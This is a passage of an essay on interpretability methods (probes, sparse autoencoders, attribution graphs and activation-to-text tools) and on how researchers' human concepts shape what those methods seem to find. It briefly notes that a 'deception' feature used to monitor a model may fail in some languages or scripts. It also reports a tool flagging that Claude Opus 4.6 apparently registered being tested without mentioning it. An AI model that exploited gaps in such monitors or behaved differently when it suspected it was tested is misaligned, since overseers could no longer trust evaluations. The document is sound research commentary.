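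Ogg and colleagues compared models with individuals and found only moderate agreement. They also ran each model repeatedly under different names, such as "Ms. Olson", to simulate a group of participants. No model reproduced the variation among the real participants, though eight people is a small sample. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) proposes comparing every participant with every other, concept by concept, to test whether people with similar experience have similar concepts. The same approach could test whether imagery or inner speech makes a difference to people's concepts.

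None of these studies gave the triplet task to people with aphantasia, so the closest evidence comes from brain scans. Tian and colleagues found that having imagery was associated with brain activity that resembled CLIP's image encoder rather than its text encoder. *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* reports that, while people tried to imagine objects, the features of an image-recognition network could be predicted from brain activity nearly as well in aphantasics as in others. Brain activity can therefore match a vision network even in someone who reports no mental image.

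### When shared structure is enough

An interpreter may reasonably reply that format doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know whether a model groups a toadstool with foods or with poisons needs to know what the model treats as similar, whether the information is stored as a picture, a set of statements or something else. The evidence on such questions is encouraging, since most of the dimensions in Du's models had obvious human names, and researchers who start with human categories will often find something that corresponds to them.

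Accepting that models and people converge doesn't require accepting the Platonic claim that they are converging on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects that claim but defends the idea that different systems share a structure of meanings. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence as a set of probabilities for events in the world. The 2026 paper argues that this is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

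Shared structure can also be useful in practice. Huh and colleagues cite work that trained a single linear layer to translate a vision model's activations into a form a language model could use. That layer was enough for the combined system to answer questions about pictures, so the two models' formats didn't have to match as long as a simple translation existed.

But somebody had to find the translation, just as researchers had to find the rotation that lined up the two Othello boards. To change what a model does, and not just predict what it will treat as similar, a researcher has to know which activations to change, and a high similarity score doesn't identify them.

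## What the cases share, and what each interpretability method assumes

In most of the cases so far, a result suggested that people or models worked in some familiar way, and a more specific test then narrowed down what the result could mean.

| What researchers observed | The human-like reading | The test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder could tell which pattern aphantasics were trying to imagine | They have pictures they don't notice | A decoder trained on seeing failed on imagining | Information about the pattern, in an unknown format |
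| Many people report talking themselves through tasks | People need an inner voice to keep track | People with little inner speech switched tasks about as well | An advantage in remembering words and judging rhymes |
| The best models outscored people at combining imagined letters | They picture the letters, or reason in sentences | Models and people often made different mistakes | Success by an unknown method |
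| Decoded city locations formed continents | The model contains a map | Word statistics gave a similar map, and probes failed on missing continents | Some information about places within countries |
| Months formed a circle | The model goes round the year | Researchers moved intermediate results between tasks | Ordinary addition, with the circle perhaps used to look up months |
| A linear probe couldn't read black and white discs | The network stores the board in a complicated way | Researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours" | A simple encoding of the board, which the network uses |
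| A model said it carried the 1 | It adds as children learn to | Researchers traced the calculation | A rough sum and a last digit, worked out in parallel |
| A vision network picked the same odd one out as people | It has the same reasons | Researchers looked for images on which the two disagreed | Shared broad categories, partly for different reasons |

Every test detected something real, but only the tests on months and addition revealed much about the steps a model takes. In most of the other cases, the format of the representation is still unknown.

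### Format, labels and use

Researchers can be wrong about the format of a representation even when they are right about its content. The world map is an example, since the researchers drew it themselves from thousands of separate activations. A plotting method can also suggest a format. Tiblias and colleagues applied three standard methods for reducing many numbers to a few to a model's activations for calendar dates. One sorts the dates into clusters but ignores their order, another shows only the directions in which the activations vary most, and the third detects straight-line relationships. None readily showed the circle that the dates form. Someone who used only the clustering method could have concluded that the model puts dates into separate bins.

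Wrong labels cause a different mistake, as with the Othello board and the "animal" dimension that also responded to cages. The best way to catch a wrong label is to look for cases where the activation would not match the label if the label were wrong.

Information can also be present without being used. In one experiment on self-report, a probe could detect from two models' activations that someone had altered their computation, while the models' own answers were no better than chance. Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe detects.

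A check for one of these mistakes may miss the others. For example, intervening on the network's representation of the Othello board showed that the network used it, but did not show that the labels were a poor choice.

### Probes: the researcher chooses the answer

The human assumption in a probe is easy to find because a researcher has to choose the labels. It matters more for labels like "pain" and "uncertainty", which people use to describe their own minds, than for a label like Oslo's latitude.

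A probe may also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe is trained to classify each word in a text as a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin to label each word in the vocabulary A or B, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which.

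Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones selectivity. In a hypothetical example, a simple probe scores 96 per cent on the real labels and 62 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity is 34 points, so the activations probably do separate nouns from verbs. A more flexible probe scores 97 and 94 per cent. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so it could have memorized nearly all the labels. Hewitt and Liang found that flexible probes were much less selective than linear ones, with little gain in accuracy on the real task.

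This kind of control works only if the same words appear in both training and testing, so it would not have exposed the problem with the world map. Each place name appears once, so a probe trained on random coordinates would fail on new places. A better control would give every country a random position on an invented globe and keep its towns together. If a probe reproduced the invented globe as accurately as the real one, the real map would be no evidence that the model represents how countries lie relative to one another.

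Running the same probe on static word embeddings tests whether word associations are enough to explain a result. Barenholtz recommends this comparison for every probe, then asking whether the language model only makes finer distinctions than the embeddings or has a different kind of structure. The most informative items would be those whose names suggest the wrong answer, such as a Norwegian village with a Spanish name. Leaving whole groups, such as countries or centuries, out of the probe's training data shows whether it has only learned where each group belongs.

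None of these checks tests whether the label is the right one. Barenholtz's discussion of the "pain axis" shows how easily a label can depend on the comparison used to find the direction. Tagliabue and colleagues computed this direction by averaging a model's activations for sentences about pain and subtracting the average for control sentences. Its cosine similarity with the direction for fear was only 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), which suggested that the model represented pain in particular. But the controls included frightening sentences, so the subtraction had removed much of what pain and fear share. When the researchers compared both with neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58, so by that measure "distress" might have been nearly as good a label.

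### Sparse autoencoders: the names come afterwards

With a sparse autoencoder, the human assumption enters after training, when a person or a language model names the features it has found. Nobody chooses labels in advance. The features are directions in the activations, and the autoencoder is trained to reproduce each activation accurately by adding up only a few of them. Features that people can't interpret would meet that goal just as well.

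*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic automated the naming of features. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Anthropic's researchers doubted that every feature was cleanly interpretable.

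A name given to a neuron based on one collection of text may not fit another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. In Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

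Random directions in the activations looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the ten highest-activating sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things, so the sentences furthest along any direction usually have something in common, and people are good at noticing what it is.

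The names given to sparse autoencoder features have similar limits, even though sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the several meanings of a neuron. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested names from Neuronpedia, a public directory, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and switching alphabets doesn't change a sentence's meaning or wording. Karne chose features that had names describing content, such as "political leaders", and that responded to both a sentence in English and a reworded version in Russian.

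In a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, these features failed to respond to 7.3 per cent of reworded English sentences, 25.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters, and 34.6 per cent of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. Karne had selected the features using English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian but can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets. Karne suspects that the model had seen less Serbian in Cyrillic. Someone using a "deception" feature to monitor a model couldn't tell from its name that it might work less well in some languages.

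The study also found good evidence of shared meaning. English sentences and reworded Russian versions activated sets of features with an average overlap of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The features' names often describe something real but don't specify how far it extends.

A feature's name may also fit too many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had named by hand and found only 235 different names. Of these features, 101 were named "plural nouns". Someone trying to identify a feature from its name would be about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven equally likely features. The most common names mostly concern grammatical number or gender, so the features were probably chosen for a study of grammar, and those in a broader sample might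 share names less often.

McCann proposes testing whether a feature's name helps someone tell a passage that activates the feature from one that activates a similar feature instead. If two features both respond to plural nouns, the name "plural nouns" might predict each one's activity very well, but it would do no better than chance at separating them.

### Would random features look as good?

A feature with a readable name and a high score may still not be a unit that the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations they built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in these activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true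 features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

Real language models have no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose features or responses they had kept at or near random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In at least one restricted version, the directions could move until their cosine similarity to their starting points fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36 per cent of their squared length. Even so, a high interpretability score evidently doesn't require a fully learned set of features.

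*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) similarly found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights could get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) is more encouraging. It also found only a slight difference in these scores, but autoencoders for a trained model did significantly better on most tests that used known labels.

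Testing against known labels, however, brings human concepts back in. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in a model for images and text, scores based on matching features to annotated concepts clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while several other scores did not. A feature that matches no annotated concept would score badly on such a test even if the model depended on it.

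### Attribution graphs and interventions

Researchers used maps called attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A person groups related features into one node and names it, so the problems with feature names also apply to the graphs. Reading a graph also encourages people to assume that a calculation breaks down into a few steps that a person could follow.

An intervention can test the names researchers give to features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a graph for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph had a "Texas" feature on the way to the answer, Austin. When researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had represented something unrelated to Texas, the swap should not have had this effect.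 The features belonged to the replacement model that researchers build to make the graph, but the new answer came from the original model, so the test is at least partly independent of the replacement model. It also takes a lot of work for a single question.

Interventions rely on a weaker assumption, but a researcher still has to decide what to change and which output counts as success. Changing a country-like feature can look like moving a city on a map, as in the experiments with Tokyo. Korznikov and colleagues tested how precisely features can be used to edit a model's answers, and their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, while the trained ones scored 0.72. Presumably many different sets of directions can be combined to produce the same change, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model divides things up the way the features do.

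The best interventions are ones for which rival explanations predict different answers, as when researchers moved Llama's results for months into addition problems.

### Tools that turn activations into sentences

Some of the newest tools make a much stronger human assumption, because they describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one at Anthropic. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

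1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction, ĥ, is close to the original activation, h, as measured by the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The researchers score the result the same way as R² for a probe, and their tools for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

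A description can be false or even unreadable and still produce a low squared error. In early experiments, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore begin by training both parts on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This resembles secondhand introspection, because a model that learned from human writing guesses what another model is thinking, and its guesses provide the style and much of the vocabulary for the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

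*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter, using a small Qwen model. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, further training removed almost all of it, because metaphors about Carthage didn't help to reconstruct anything. When Claude gave deliberately false descriptions, 99.3 per cent of the finished tool's statements were implausible, but it still scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a tool that began with honest guesses. Even with honest guesses, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during further training.

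False descriptions can still help if they contain the right clues. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and those words seem to account for most of the descriptions' usefulness. A tool trained only on the final paragraph of each description scored 0.67.

Larger models do better, but not well enough to take single statements literally. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the theme of a passage 64 per cent of the time and about specific details 24 per cent of the time. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four tools Anthropic had released for open models. For each tool, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims. When a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell,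 one tool's description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

The descriptions were still useful, because another model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative but less accurate as training went on. Changing how the training scores a reconstruction limited the growth in false claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also developed ways to reduce false claims and to let the tool use activations from several layers and positions. They found that long training can make the tool worse at some of the auditing tasks it is meant for.

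Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can pass the test by identifying an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose the description is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second half could be false or missing without lowering the score.

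The tool is most useful when researchers can check what it suggests in another way. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Its descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led researchers to look for and find faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

Hidden beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. It tended to flag a smaller share when researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about how test-like a prompt is. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that only registered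 artificial wording would respond in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

In experiments by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice, but nobody has such a record of what a model believes.

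Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, has a heading about what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". The technical paper is more careful. It recommends reading the tool's descriptions for recurring themes, and says they reveal nothing about the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses. The tool therefore can't show whether a model pictures a scene, even when its description of the scene is vivid.

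### Finding concepts that people don't have

Researchers have also tried to start from the model's concepts instead of their own. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of the chess program AlphaZero for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it searched and rejected. They kept a direction only if it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and another network could learn the corresponding concept from example positions.

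Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four improved, though some of this may have come from practice, and four players are very few. But the study suggests that people can learn something from a network through examples, without already having a word for it. Chess makes this easier because a move is good if it helps to win, whereas researchers have no comparable standard for most of what a language model does.

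Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for language models' concepts. To create a word, they add one new vector to the model's vocabulary and train only that vector on examples. They used one new word to control the length of the model's answers and another to control their variety.

In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models what such words meant, then checked these self-reports against the models' behaviour by putting each definition in a prompt in place of the new word. They also found words that produced the same behaviour as the new word, although a person would see no connection in meaning. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model may use ordinary English words in ways that people don't expect.

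So far, researchers have mostly chosen what the training examples have in common, such as being short, so the new words still begin with human concepts. A more ambitious study could combine the two approaches: find a direction that matters to a language model without first naming it, create a word for it, and test whether people can learn to use the word correctly from examples.

### Do researchers really introspect?

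Interpretability researchers train probes on coordinates, count errors and run controls. They rarely consult their own minds on purpose, so the word "introspection" overstates what usually happens. Choosing latitude as a label and black and white for Othello discs were mistakes that came from taking ordinary human descriptions for granted, not from introspection. This is closer to the typical mind fallacy, in which people also don't notice that they are assuming anything.

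The caution applies when a label names a mental state, such as "pain" or "belief". It applies most clearly to tools that learn from guesses about what a model is thinking, because the assumption is written into the instructions.

Using a human concept to describe a process doesn't mean assuming that the process is human-like. This answers another objection, that complaining about human concepts is pointless because any explanation for people has to use them. Angles and circles, for example, are human concepts that explain how some language models add, although nobody learns to add that way at school. People can understand a strange process in familiar terms once they have found out what it is, but it is a mistake to expect the process to be familiar because the terms are.

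The caution matters least for tests that don't require anyone to name what is inside the model. The Othello test, for example, checked whether a network allowed the same moves after different games had led to the same board. Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't depend on a human account of the network either, unless the score used to compare them does. Moving an activation from one problem to another and recording the answer also requires few assumptions about the format of the model's representations.

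It also matters little when a researcher only needs to predict something, such as which answers are likely to be wrong, as long as someone keeps checking that the probe works on new kinds of questions.
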